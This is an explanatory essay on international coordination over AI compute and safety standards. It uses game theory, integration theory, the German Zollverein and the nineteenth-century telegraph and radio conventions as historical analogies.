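# How rival states coordinate on AI compute and safety standards without a shared authority

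## How states agree on technical rules without a common government

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states to agree on common technical rules for how to test AI models, what counts as a safe product, and who may buy or rent large amounts of computing power. The two states that matter most, the United States and China, compete with each other and accept no government above them. If either breaks a promise, no court can penalize it. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common authority anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder.

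Rival states have agreed on technical rules without a common government for almost two centuries. German states did so when they formed a customs union in 1834, as did the governments that connected their telegraph lines in the 1850s and 1860s and the signatories of the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) listed three ways states do this: tacit cooperation, formal negotiation, and the creation of regimes, which are standing sets of rules for one area of policy. Oye also said it is harder to explain why cooperation emerges in some cases and not in others.

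### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Governments that want to influence AI often start with chips, partly because chips are physical goods that customs officers can count.

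An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves by giving it set tasks and scoring the results. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it fulfils.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for a product, process, measurement or test. A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres, so a printer made in one country can use paper made in another. Mattli and Büthe (2003) counted standards among the most important barriers to trade other than tariffs, because a product that meets one country's specification may not meet another's. A later chapter by Büthe and Mattli, *Standards for global markets* (2010), treated standards as instruments of governance.

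Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product or process meets a standard. For example, a laboratory crash-tests a sample of a child's car seat before the seat goes on sale. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one state accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own. A driver with a Spanish licence, for instance, may drive in Germany without taking the German test. If two states share a standard but lack mutual recognition, the manufacturer has to pay for two crash tests against the same specification. To drop the second test, each government has to trust the other's examiners, which is much harder for rivals than agreeing on the text of a standard.

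### Cooperation one task at a time

In functional cooperation, states work together on one practical task without merging their political authority. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, made the classic case for it in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Planners were then debating whether to revive something like the League of Nations or build a federation. Mitrany thought that states would refuse to give up the sovereignty a federation needs, and that a league would leave their rivalries unchanged. He proposed that states with a shared need set up an agency with authority over that need alone. The task would determine which states belonged. A railway agency might cover a continent, while aviation and broadcasting would need something close to a worldwide body. He expected peace to come as a by-product, once people depended on services that a war would cut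 off.

According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, those who worked on the Charter of the United Nations took Mitrany's functionalism into account, particularly in setting up the specialised agencies, which handle single fields such as health or civil aviation. This is evidence that he influenced how governments designed institutions, but not that the agencies made war less likely. The postal and telegraph unions had already been working this way for decades before he wrote.

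Mitrany explained less about how cooperation on one task would lead to the next. Ernst Haas, a political scientist in the United States, offered an explanation in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), which studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in the early 1950s. Haas argued that cooperation on one task creates pressure for cooperation on neighbouring ones, an effect he called spillover. For example, once six countries form a single market in coal, a national railway can still favour domestic producers by charging more to carry foreign coal. Producers who have invested in the wider market now want common rules on freight, and officials of the joint authority, whose own role would grow, are glad to propose them. Trade unions and parties notice where decisions are being taken and move some of their lobbying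 there. Each group follows its own interest, and none needs to be committed to European unity. Haas's account became known as neofunctionalism.

Niemann and Schmitter (2009) observe that writers have since used the word "spillover" for quite different phenomena. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, defends Haas's theory as a dynamic one against the usual static and stylised reading. A claim that AI cooperation will "spill over" from shared tests to shared limits is empty until someone names the companies, officials or ministries that would push for the next step.

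The main objection to Haas's theory is that states stop integrating when security is at stake. In 1952 the same six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army, but in 1954 the French National Assembly refused to ratify it. *E.B・ハースの統合論* (a Japanese article on Haas's theory of integration) recounts the criticism of the Japanese political scientist Takehiko Kamo, who concluded from this that the politics of defence and strategy does not easily give way to the politics of welfare and aid, and that the gap between them may be too wide to cross. Another critic in the same article, Sakio Takayanagi, pointed to President Charles de Gaulle, who tried to use the supranational institutions of economic integration for France's benefit rather than trying to wreck integration.

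One parliamentary defeat is not enough to establish a general law. The collapse of the army plan did not stop economic spillover, since the six states went on to found the European Economic Community in 1957. But it does suggest that the boundary lay between welfare and defence. That boundary matters for AI because the same model may summarise medical records and find weaknesses in a rival's power grid, so states have no purely welfare-related area in which to start cooperating.

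Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) declared theories of regional integration obsolescent because governments no longer behaved as three of their assumptions required. The theories assumed that integration ends in some definable set of institutions, that a government torn between its regional partners and outsiders will side with the partners, and that governments decide by small separate steps, without an overall plan. Haas now saw governments linking issues together to cope with a turbulent industrial environment, and he thought this was unlikely to lead to any "final" set of regional institutions. The assumption about outsiders matters most for AI, because a state inside an agreement may well have more at stake with a power outside it than with its fellow members.

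### Choosing a common standard

Functionalism explains why states might want to cooperate on a task, but it explains less about why some agreements hold by themselves while others need inspectors. Two small games help explain the difference. Each treats a state as a single decision-maker with two options, which is a severe simplification, and lists State A's payoff first and State B's second. For most of what follows, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

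In the standards game, each state has its own standard and would like the other to adopt it, but both lose if they end up with different ones.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the two states settle on A's standard. B would prefer its own, but if B leaves alone, its payoff drops from 2 to 0. If A leaves alone, its payoff drops from 3 to 0. The same holds with the roles reversed if they settle on B's standard. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by switching alone.

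If the two states choose at the same moment without talking, they may fail to settle on the same standard. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each state insists on its own standard three times in five. They then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each can expect a payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 that a state gets by accepting its rival's standard. Both therefore have a reason to negotiate, even the state that will end up adopting its rival's standard.

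*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) calls such problems dilemmas of common aversions: the parties prefer different outcomes but want to avoid the same one. A convention is often enough to coordinate them. The book version, *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990), gives as examples the common railway gauge of Western Europe and the rule that flight control centres keep enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not speak the local language. A pilot would gain nothing by secretly ignoring that rule. Similarly, a state that leaves a coordination agreement does so openly, accepting a loss to press for different terms, so the other members have little need to police the agreement.

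Such agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep them even though no authority can compel it to. Stein uses the term more narrowly than some economists do, applying it only when a state that breaks an agreement is immediately hurt by doing so, rather than by what others later do to it.

Even when states want a common standard, they can disagree about whose to adopt, and sometimes that is the only dispute. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied radio and television broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. He found that the disputes were mostly about which of several workable arrangements to adopt, each better for some states than for others, and that relative power explained the results better than institutional design did. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed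 on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, no regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more even and states needed one another's cooperation, they created regimes, and new technologies that shifted bargaining power led to new rules. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, traces a similar argument about social rules in general to the political scientist Jack Knight, who used the same kind of game to show why power matters more to how rules emerge than most economists think.

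The weaker party does not always have to lose. Stein contrasts two rules for cars that meet at a crossroads. Under one, Cadillacs go first and Volkswagens wait, which he calls "coordination for the powerful". Under the other, the car on the right goes first, so over time each driver goes first about half the time. States can similarly take one test method from one country and the next from another.

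Rivalry can prevent agreement even in this game, where both states gain from a common standard. Suppose State B cares only about the gap between itself and A. B is one point behind under A's standard but level with A if there is no common standard, so it prefers no agreement. Stein's book argues that many international conflicts arise from this kind of competitive calculation, and not just from the lack of a world government. A government that sees a foreign AI standard chiefly as an advantage for foreign companies may reject an agreement that would leave both sides better off.

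### Agreeing to hold back

The restraint game is a prisoners' dilemma. Each state can slow down for safety or cut safety to move faster, and each gains most when it cuts safety while the other holds back.

| | B holds back | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by cutting whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or cuts (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both cut and end with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each side still gains by breaking it. Stein called these situations dilemmas of common interests and their remedy collaboration, which requires ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. His example is the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had to define cheating, make it observable and set procedures for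 verification, by which each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement.

Suppose the other members discover a breach with probability *q* and then impose a penalty *c* on the offender, such as cutting off trade. The expected payoff from cutting safety is then 4 − *qc* if the other state holds back and 2 − *qc* if it does not. Restraint is better in both cases when *qc* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4, the highest payoff a breach could have brought. Poor verification therefore requires heavy penalties, which rivals seldom accept in advance.

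Repeated dealings can also sustain restraint. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two states that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that if it shoots one down, it will lose its own. Suppose two states play the restraint game every year, each holding back until it discovers a breach and never again after that, and each valuing next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until it is discovered and 2 a year from then on, while keeping the agreement yields a steady 3. If discovery takes *k* years, cheating brings no advantage as long as *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. The longest delay the agreement can survive is therefore six years if *d* is 0.9, and one year if *d* is 0.7.

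A government that thinks the AI race will end soon places little weight on future interactions (a low *d*), and needs its inspectors to detect violations quickly. Stein doubted that repeated interaction alone could sustain cooperation between states, because a state can disappear and the stakes are often so high that states fear exploitation too much to cooperate.

### Which AI questions belong where

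A shared format for AI tests looks like the standards game. Two government laboratories cannot compare results if their tests do not match. Each would like the other to adopt its format, if only because its own companies already prepare for it, but sharing either format is more useful to both than keeping two. Agreeing on common vocabulary is similar, and probably easier, since few governments care deeply which definition of "AI agent" prevails. Incident reports also fit this pattern, up to a point. With a common form, engineers in one country can learn from a fault reported in another.

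Limits on training belong to the restraint game. If one country caps the compute a developer may use for a single model and its rival secretly does not, the rival ends up with the stronger model. Delaying a release to leave time for evaluations creates the same problem, because whoever skips the delay takes the customers. In both cases, a party can break the agreement in secret and benefit immediately.

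A single problem can involve both standards and restraint. Agreeing on an incident form is a standards game, but reporting one's own failures honestly takes restraint. Problems can also move from one game to the other. Stein describes how the radio spectrum filled up as the number of states grew. Some latecomers came to prefer a jammed frequency to no frequency at all, hoping the other broadcaster would give up. The problem had changed from avoiding interference to competing for scarce frequencies.

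Fearon goes further and rejects the choice between the two games. Almost any treaty can take many forms, so states must first bargain over which one to adopt, and in most cases they must then monitor and enforce it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also hold out for better terms because those terms will last longer. Fearon also complains that most of the work in applying such games is deciding what the players want and what counts as cooperating. Both points seem right for AI. Before two governments can verify a delay in releasing frontier models, they have to agree which models count as frontier, how long the delay lasts and whose tests to run during it, and each of those choices will suit one country's companies better than the other's.

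### What to ask of each agreement

The theories raise two questions about any such agreement. The first is what the members shared, which could be a vocabulary, a test, a market or a limit. A common test may need only a convention, whereas a limit needs verification. The second is who decided. Krasner's cases give reason to look beyond the formal vote to the state whose standard the others adopted.

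Most of these agreements begin as partial blocs, in which a group of states adopts common rules while at least one state important to the matter stays outside. A shared standard automatically hurts outsiders because their goods are no longer compatible, and a customs union also diverts trade away from them. Under a shared limit, however, outsiders may gain, because the restricted activity can move to places where the rules do not apply (leakage). Members then have to deliberately penalize states for staying out, and a small coalition may not hold together long enough to do so.

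Accession is when a state joins an existing agreement that it did not help found. A state may accede because the rules are worth having, or because the founders have made staying out unbearable. When a state signed therefore matters less than which rules it could still change at that point.

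## The German customs union of 1834

The Zollverein (German for "customs union") was an agreement among sovereign German states to abolish tariffs on each other's goods and charge a common tariff on everyone else's. It began on 1 January 1834, but its members had no common government until 1871. Each kept its own ruler, army and foreign policy. Every full member could veto any change to the tariff, but Prussia, by far the largest, got its way in most of the important disputes.

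### From Prussia's tariff to a union

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Germany consisted of 39 states in a loose confederation that could act only by unanimous consent. Most states taxed goods at their borders, including goods that were only passing through. Friedrich List, an economist who led a merchants' association, complained in 1819 that anyone trading between Hamburg and Austria had to cross ten states and pay ten transit dues.

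Prussia wanted a simpler system of duties because its territory was split in two, with other states between the part around Berlin and the part on the Rhine, and because its debts were more than four times its yearly income. In 1818 it abolished its internal duties and set a single tariff at its outer border. Between 1819 and 1831 its revenue from foreign goods rose from about 6 million to more than 16 million thalers.

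The new customs border ran around several tiny states that lay inside Prussia. Their merchants now paid Prussian duty on imports, and their rulers received none of it. Prussia offered to include these enclaves in its customs territory and pay them a share of the revenue based on population. Schwarzburg-Sondershausen accepted in 1819. Anhalt-Köthen, a duchy on the Elbe, held out until 1828, while traders shipped goods up the river to it and then smuggled them into Prussia.

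Larger states tried to organise without Prussia. In January 1828 Bavaria and Württemberg formed a southern customs union. A month later Prussia signed a treaty with Hesse-Darmstadt, a small state in worse financial trouble than any other in Germany. Hesse-Darmstadt adopted the Prussian tariff, and in return Prussia agreed that neither could change it without the other's consent. According to Huning and Wolf (2026), in *How Britain Unified Germany*, the deal did little for Prussia's revenue but was valuable because it put pressure on neighbouring states, which recognised this at once. In September 1828 Hanover, Saxony, Hesse-Cassel and several others formed a central union. They set no common tariff but promised one another not to join any other customs union.

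Hesse-Cassel was the first to break the promise. It lay between the two halves of Prussia and relied on duties on goods crossing its territory by road. In 1830 Belgium broke away from the Netherlands, which gave Rotterdam a competitor in Antwerp, and the following year the Dutch agreed to cheaper navigation on the Rhine. Traffic moved from the Hessian roads to the river. Angry citizens had already wrecked customs offices in Hesse-Cassel, and in August 1831 its government joined Prussia's customs system. Austria and Britain tried and failed to have the confederation's courts punish the breach. Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony and the Thuringian states signed in 1833, and the Zollverein began in January 1834 with about 23.5 million people.

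### How the members ran it

The Zollverein had no parliament and hardly any staff. It rested on treaties that ran for eight years at first and twelve years after each renewal. Government delegates met in a general congress, where any full member could block a change. The small Thuringian states shared one vote, and the enclaves had none. Each state employed its own customs officers, who applied the common tariff wherever the state's border was also the union's.

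This arrangement gave each state a reason to cheat. A customs officer in Bavaria collected money that mostly belonged to other governments, and a lenient officer could attract trade to his own town. The members therefore posted officials to one another's customs offices to check the books and procedures. In the terms of the restraint game, this was verification, and it was fairly intrusive for states that prized their sovereignty. A state that cheated also risked losing its place in the union, which was worth much more than it could gain by undertaxing a few shipments of sugar.

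The common tariff led to common measures. It taxed many goods by weight, so customs officers needed a common hundredweight, which they set at 50 kilograms. In the 1850s many members adopted it for everyday trade as well. Coordination also spread to coinage when the southern states agreed on a common gulden in 1837 and the members fixed the northern thaler at one and three-quarter gulden in 1838. This is about the best nineteenth-century example of Haas's spillover, but it stayed within commerce, and the members never agreed on a single currency.

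The veto protected a member only while a treaty lasted. When the treaty expired, Prussia could refuse to renew it except on new conditions, and a state that disliked them had to consider leaving the union. Any member could make the same threat, but few would have lost as little as Prussia by carrying it out.

### Dividing the revenue

The members pooled their customs revenue and deducted the cost of collecting it. Each state then received a share of the remainder in proportion to its population.

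An invented case with round numbers shows why small states liked the formula. Money is in millions of thalers.

| | Population | Duties collected | Cost of collection | Net revenue | Net revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small state alone** | 1 million | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 thalers |
| **Large state alone** | 9 million | 9.0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.90 thalers |
| **Union of the two** | 10 million | 9.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.86 thalers |

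The small state's net revenue rises from 0.3 million to 0.86 million, nearly three times as much, while the large state's falls from 8.1 million to 7.74 million. Together they gain only the 0.2 million they save by no longer guarding the border between them, so most of the small state's gain comes from the large state.

Two features of the example are realistic. A small state has more border per inhabitant, so it spends more of its revenue on guards. An inland state earns little from goods already taxed on the way. Under the formula, if a sack of coffee bound for Munich entered the union at a Prussian customs office on the Rhine, Bavaria still received a share of the duty.

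The formula had exceptions for states that could do well alone. When Hanover, which had its own coast, agreed to join in 1851, Prussia promised it more per head than the other members received.

### Trade created and trade diverted

A customs union differs from free trade because it removes tariffs among its members but keeps them against outsiders. The economist Jacob Viner explained the difference in *The Customs Union Issue* (1950), for which the Zollverein was the classic case. Trade creation occurs when members stop making something at high cost and buy it from a cheaper member. Trade diversion occurs when they switch from a cheap outsider to a more expensive member only because the member's goods are now duty-free.

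Suppose Württemberg charges a duty of 20 on every imported bale of cloth. A bale costs 100 to make in Württemberg and 85 in Saxony, so Saxon cloth costs 105 after duty and people in Württemberg buy local cloth. Once the two states share a customs union, the duty disappears and they buy Saxon cloth at 85. This shift to a producer who spends 15 less on labour and materials per bale is called trade creation.

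Suppose Württemberg imports iron, which costs 70 a load from Britain and 80 from Saxony. With a duty of 20 on both, British iron sells for 90 and Saxon iron for 100, so buyers choose the British. In the union, Saxon iron pays no duty and sells for 80, so buyers switch to it. They save 10 on each load, but the treasury loses the 20 it used to collect, leaving the country 10 worse off. This switch to a costlier supplier is called trade diversion. The same test applies to any bloc that lowers barriers only among its members, such as the proposed one among certified AI jurisdictions.

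Keller and Shiue (2014), in *Endogenous Formation of Free Trade Agreements*, judged that the Zollverein diverted rather little trade. Most German trade was already with other German states, and more than half of the union's revenue between 1833 and 1842 came from colonial goods such as sugar and tobacco, many of which no member could supply. This is a reasonable inference from what people traded, though not a measurement of diversion. It also leaves out a cost to consumers, since joining raised the tax on goods such as coffee in Bavaria. Just before 1834, Bavaria and Württemberg charged about 47 per cent on non-essentials of this kind, while the union of Prussia and Hesse charged 74 per cent.

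### What the union did to prices

If traders can move wheat freely between two cities, wheat prices there should differ by little more than the cost of transport. A tariff widens the gap. Keller and Shiue used this gap to measure the union's effect, with wheat prices from 40 cities in 14 states at five-year intervals between 1820 and 1880. They compared pairs of cities in different states and obtained 3,570 price gaps.

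The simplest comparison is between the ten years before 1834 and the ten years after. The average price gap fell from about 22 to 15 per cent between cities that lost the customs border between them in 1834, but only from about 17 to 16 per cent between other pairs of cities. However, states chose when to join, and those that joined in 1834 may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected prices.

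To isolate the union's effect on how wheat prices converged, Keller and Shiue needed a factor that influenced when a state joined but did not otherwise affect convergence. They chose distance from the North Sea or Baltic coast, measured relative to the average for the pairs of cities still outside the union. Southern states depended on the union for a customs-free route to the sea, so they joined early. As distant states joined, the average among those left outside fell. This raised the relative distance of every remaining state, so the measure reflected the growing pressure on each to join.

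By this method, removing customs borders cut the price gap by about 5.5 percentage points. The typical gap in the 1820s was about 18 per cent, so the union removed a little under a third of it. An ordinary regression, which does not account for states choosing when to join, gave 1.4 points. The 5.5-point estimate also includes the effects of simpler currencies and measures. It is smaller than the effect the same two economists found for railways.

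The direction of this effect seems more certain than its size. Nobody can test directly whether distance from the coast affected wheat prices only through customs. But Keller and Shiue controlled for the cost of building railways, the length of French occupation, river shipping and other possible influences one at a time, and the effect of distance remained each time. Most of their other checks gave estimates between 4 and 9 points. However, when they treated all the cities as free of customs borders from 1855 to 1875, a period of general liberalisation, the estimate tripled to about 17 points.

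### Why states joined, and why Prussia wanted them

The economic historian Florian Ploeckl has studied the membership talks as a bargaining game in which Prussia set the agenda. In *A novel institution*, Ploeckl (2020) asks why Prussia negotiated with the states one after another instead of at a general conference. He argues that each new member left the states still outside worse off. Suppose a state earns 10 a year on its own. At a general conference it can refuse any offer below 10, because without an agreement everything stays as it is. If its neighbours have already joined Prussia and their tariffs now block its trade, it may earn only 6 outside, and it will accept an offer of 7. Negotiating in sequence thus let Prussia offer each later member less. In *The Zollverein and the Formation of a Customs Union*, Ploeckl (2010) traces the harm to outsiders through their revenue, trade policy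 and domestic politics.

The same reasoning helps explain why Prussia wanted a customs union rather than a free trade area, in which each member sets its own tariff on goods from outside. Prussia did better under a common tariff. A free trade area also needs officials who can tell where goods come from, or importers will bring everything in through the member with the lowest tariff. *The Zollverein and the sequence of a customs union* (Ploeckl, 2015) uses the bargaining model to explain the order in which the states joined.

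Huning and Wolf trace Prussia's power to set the agenda to a border it had not wanted. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, Prussia asked for the whole kingdom of Saxony, which bordered its heartland. Britain wanted a strong state on the Rhine to guard against France and helped push Prussia westward, so Prussia received only part of Saxony, along with the Rhineland and Westphalia. This gave it control of much of the Rhine as well as the Elbe, when moving goods by water was far cheaper than by road.

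*How Britain Unified Germany* calculates the cheapest route from London to each of 41 German states and finds that states whose route crossed Prussia joined the customs union earlier. In an earlier version with the same title (Wolf and Huning, 2019), this alone accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in joining dates. That version also held that distance from the sea mattered only as a proxy for dependence on Prussia. In the published regressions, both distance from the sea and a route through Prussia matter, a weaker claim that is broadly consistent with Keller and Shiue.

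Huning and Wolf acknowledge that 41 states all watching one another make a poor statistical sample, so they also ran a simulation. In it, each state sets its tariff on a basket of sugar, coffee and spirits to raise as much revenue as it can, merchants choose the cheapest route after duties, and the states adjust in turn until tariffs settle. The treaty of February 1828 raises Hesse-Darmstadt's revenue, leaves Prussia's unchanged and lowers everyone else's. Opening the Rhine then removes much of Hesse-Cassel's income. When they reran the simulation with the borders Prussia had asked for in Vienna, no union between east and west formed, because an independent Rhineland did better alone.

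The two studies disagree somewhat about why states joined. Keller and Shiue doubt that revenue was the main reason, since several small and indebted states joined late. They consider market access more important. Huning and Wolf assume that every state sought to maximise revenue. Most of the disagreement disappears, however, because in their account a state's revenue depended more on its location than its size, so a small state with a profitable road could wait to join.

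The simulation explains the followers better than it explains Prussia, which signed its first important treaty for no immediate gain. Friedrich von Motz, the Prussian finance minister, wrote in 1829 that agreements with the southern and Hessian states might reduce customs income for a time, but that later financial and political gains would more than make up for it. Prussia wanted to join its two halves and lead Germany, motives the model leaves out.

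### Shutting Austria out

Austria, Prussia's rival for that leadership, did not at first want to be in a customs union. In the early 1820s it turned down calls to lead one, partly because much of its trade went down the Danube towards the Black Sea and because its manufacturers relied on high tariffs.

By 1849 Austria had changed its mind. Its minister of commerce, Karl Ludwig von Bruck, proposed a customs union of the whole Austrian Empire and all the German states, with some 70 million people. Several southern and central governments liked the idea, since Austria would balance Prussia inside the union. Prussia responded by signing the treaty with Hanover in 1851, which promised a better route between Prussia's two halves and to the North Sea. Prussia then gave notice that the existing Zollverein treaties would end in 1853. The governments that had favored Austria's plan renewed with Prussia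 rather than form a union with Austria, which would have put a customs border between them and the northern ports.

Austria settled for a commercial treaty with Prussia in February 1853. Each side charged lower duties on the other's goods than on those from other countries. They also agreed to discuss a full customs union from 1860, but those talks failed.

In 1862 Prussia signed a trade treaty with France that would keep Austria out of the Zollverein. The treaty cut duties to levels that Austrian manufacturers did not think they could survive. It also promised France any concession that Prussia gave to another country, so Austria could no longer receive special terms. Austria then offered to join the Zollverein with its whole empire, and Bavaria and Württemberg refused to accept the French treaty. Formally, their veto was enough to block it, but the Zollverein treaties were due to expire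 at the end of 1865, and Prussia announced that it would renew them only with states that accepted the new tariff. Saxony accepted first, others followed, and the last holdouts gave in by October 1864. Ploeckl's account of the 1830s fits this episode too, since each state that accepted left the rest with more to lose by refusing.

Keller and Shiue attribute Austria's absence from the customs union to its protectionism and its competition with Prussia. Protectionism would have kept Austria out in the 1820s without any effort by Prussia. By 1862 the Austrian government was willing to relax its protectionism, but Prussia chose a tariff that Austria could not easily match.

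### War between members

In June 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war, and many members of the Zollverein took Austria's side, including Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony, Hanover, Baden and both Hessian states. More than thirty years of shared revenue had not secured their loyalty to Prussia, and most of them had just renewed the union on Prussia's terms. Customs officers went on collecting the common duties during the fighting.

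Prussia won the 1866 war against Austria within weeks. It annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, and formed a federation with the remaining northern states. The peace treaties restored the customs union with the southern states but let either side end it at six months' notice, so Prussia no longer had to wait for a treaty to expire before it could leave. In 1867 Prussia obtained a new constitution for the union, under which a council of governments and an elected customs parliament decided by majority. The other members lost their veto, but Prussia could still block changes to the existing customs rules.

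In 1868, southern voters elected deputies to the customs parliament, which many people expected to grow into a parliament for all Germany. Opponents of closer union with Prussia won all 17 seats in Württemberg and a majority in Bavaria. The southern states entered a German empire only in 1871, after fighting alongside Prussia in a war with France.

The Zollverein may have contributed to this unification, but customs membership and political membership did not always coincide. Luxembourg belonged to the Zollverein from 1842 and never joined the empire, while Hamburg and Bremen belonged to the empire from the start but stayed outside its customs border until 1888. Huning and Wolf, despite their title, claim only that the customs union made political unification under Prussia more likely, for instance by helping Prussia's western provinces to industrialise. That is plausible but hard to test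 with only one case. The customs union gave Prussia enough influence over its neighbours' trade and budgets to win every tariff dispute with them after 1850. But most of those neighbours fought Prussia over who should govern Germany, and gave way only after they lost.

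## The telegraph and radio conventions, 1850–1912

Austria and Prussia, rivals for control of the German customs union, founded a telegraph union in July 1850. Four months later they came close to war over the leadership of Germany, but the telegraph union survived and other states joined it. In 1865 its members and those of a western European union formed the International Telegraph Union, now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Agreement on radio was harder to reach because the company with the most stations made money by refusing messages from its competitors' equipment.

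### What a border cost

In the early 1850s a telegram from Paris to the Grand Duchy of Baden stopped in Strasbourg, where France and Baden each kept a clerk in the same office. According to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), an anniversary history, the French clerk wrote out the message and handed it to his colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on through Kehl, across the Rhine.

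Prices were another obstacle. Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran the Norwegian telegraphs, recalled in 1885 that each administration had kept its domestic rates low and balanced its budget by charging as much as it could for foreign messages, even those only passing through. The high charges were hardest on countries at the edge of Europe, like Norway, because their telegrams had to cross several other countries.

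Prussia had a particular reason to negotiate because other states lay between its provinces. In 1848 it needed 15 agreements with German governments to run lines from Berlin to its own borders. A treaty with Austria followed in October 1849, with a joint station at Oderberg on the Austrian side. The line could carry only one message at a time, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

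### Two unions become one

The *State Treaty Between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850* founded the Austro-German Telegraph Union at Dresden. It covered only messages between members and let each government choose its own equipment, so clerks would normally still copy telegrams at the border. But the treaty standardised how the members ran and paid for the service. Government telegrams went first. The price of a telegram depended on the number of words and the distance, and the states that carried it divided the charge in proportion to the distance it travelled on their wires. If a telegram travelled 40 miles on Prussian wires and 20 on Saxon ones, Prussia kept two-thirds of the money. Every three months the administrations checked one another's accounts and paid the difference in cash.

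A year later, in Vienna, the members agreed to join their lines physically and to use Morse's telegraph apparatus on all international routes, which made the border clerks unnecessary. The choice may have been easier because Morse was an American, so no European government had to accept a rival's invention.

Belgium, France, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland formed the West European Telegraph Union in 1855. Their convention set lower rates and allowed telegrams in five languages, but was otherwise almost the same as the Austro-German one. The Netherlands belonged to both unions. Prussia had already signed a treaty with France and Belgium in 1852, for itself and the rest of the Austro-German union. Eleven more states joined an expanded version of that treaty between 1859 and 1861.

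The western union proposed a merger and invited the Austro-German union to a conference in Berne in 1858. The Austro-German union did not attend, but it asked the Swiss hosts to draft a text every state could accept, and it acceded to the result the next year. By then, according to ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a single telegram in Europe might fall under three similar but not fully consistent conventions in turn, depending on its route.

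In 1864 France invited the other European governments, except Britain, to Paris to agree on a single treaty. Twenty states signed it in May 1865. The treaty mostly unified the terms of earlier ones, and only 11 of its 63 articles were new. The signatories adopted Morse code, opened the international telegraph to everyone and guaranteed the secrecy of messages. They set uniform tariffs, although Russia and Turkey could charge more for their distant eastern territories, and they kept all international accounts in French francs.

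### How the union made its rules

France supplied the first draft and the chairman, but senior telegraph officials from all the delegations worked out the final text. Each delegation had one vote and a simple majority decided, so the city of Hamburg had as much say as Russia. Prussia had defeated Denmark the year before, yet the head of the Prussian telegraphs told his Danish counterpart that he had never seen a telegraph system as well organised as Denmark's.

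The members agreed to revise the treaty at regular conferences, and any other state could join by notifying France. They also followed the Austro-German union, which in 1857 had put its lasting principles in a convention and its technical rules in separate regulations. At St Petersburg in 1875, governments shortened the convention and moved most of the detail into the regulations, which the telegraph administrations could then revise without a new treaty. The ITU, which now also writes some AI standards, still separates the two.

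France failed to get a permanent commission with a delegate from every member. In 1868 the members accepted a more modest Swiss proposal for a bureau in Berne with a permanent director. The bureau collected and published information on lines and tariffs and circulated proposals before each conference. It could not vote, change a rule, inspect a telegraph office or penalise a member.

It seldom needed such powers. An administration that ignored the common code would have garbled its own customers' telegrams, so the technical rules were largely self-enforcing, as in the standards game. Members had more reason to cheat on payments, but the offices at both ends of a line handled the same messages, so each side could check the other's accounts against its own.

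France had left Britain out because private companies ran the British telegraphs and the government had no network to commit. Some of those companies had already agreed to follow the western union's rules. Britain took part in the 1868 conference on behalf of India, where the state ran the telegraph. The British Post Office took over the domestic companies in 1870, and Britain joined in its own right the following year. The United States kept its telegraphs private and stayed out.

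### Why Marconi refused rival messages

Around 1900 the main commercial use of radio, then called wireless telegraphy, was to send Morse code between ships and the shore. The leading company, which Guglielmo Marconi had founded in London in 1897, ran its own coast stations. Except in emergencies, it did not let its operators exchange messages with ships that used another maker's equipment. It had a similar agreement with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which had signal stations on many coasts.

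The company argued that its rivals infringed its patents and should not benefit from stations it had built at great expense. It also had a simpler commercial motive. Suppose company A has 80 coast stations and company B has 20.

| | Stations open to a ship with A's equipment | Stations open to a ship with B's equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company serves only its own customers** | 80 | 20 |
| **Every station serves every ship** | 100 | 100 |

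Open exchange gives every ship, including those of A's customers, access to more stations. But A loses its lead of 60 stations, which was the main reason to buy from it, and has to compete on price and quality. If A keeps refusing, shipowners who want the larger network will choose A, and B may go out of business. Like the rival states in Stein's book, A may prefer no common rule because it wants to stay ahead.

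The telegraph unions did not face this problem. Suppose two unions have ten members each. Before a merger, each member can reach nine others on common terms, and afterwards it can reach 19. The larger a union becomes, the more an outside state gains by joining. Members did not lose customers to one another, because France, for example, could not sell telegraph services inside Prussia anyway.

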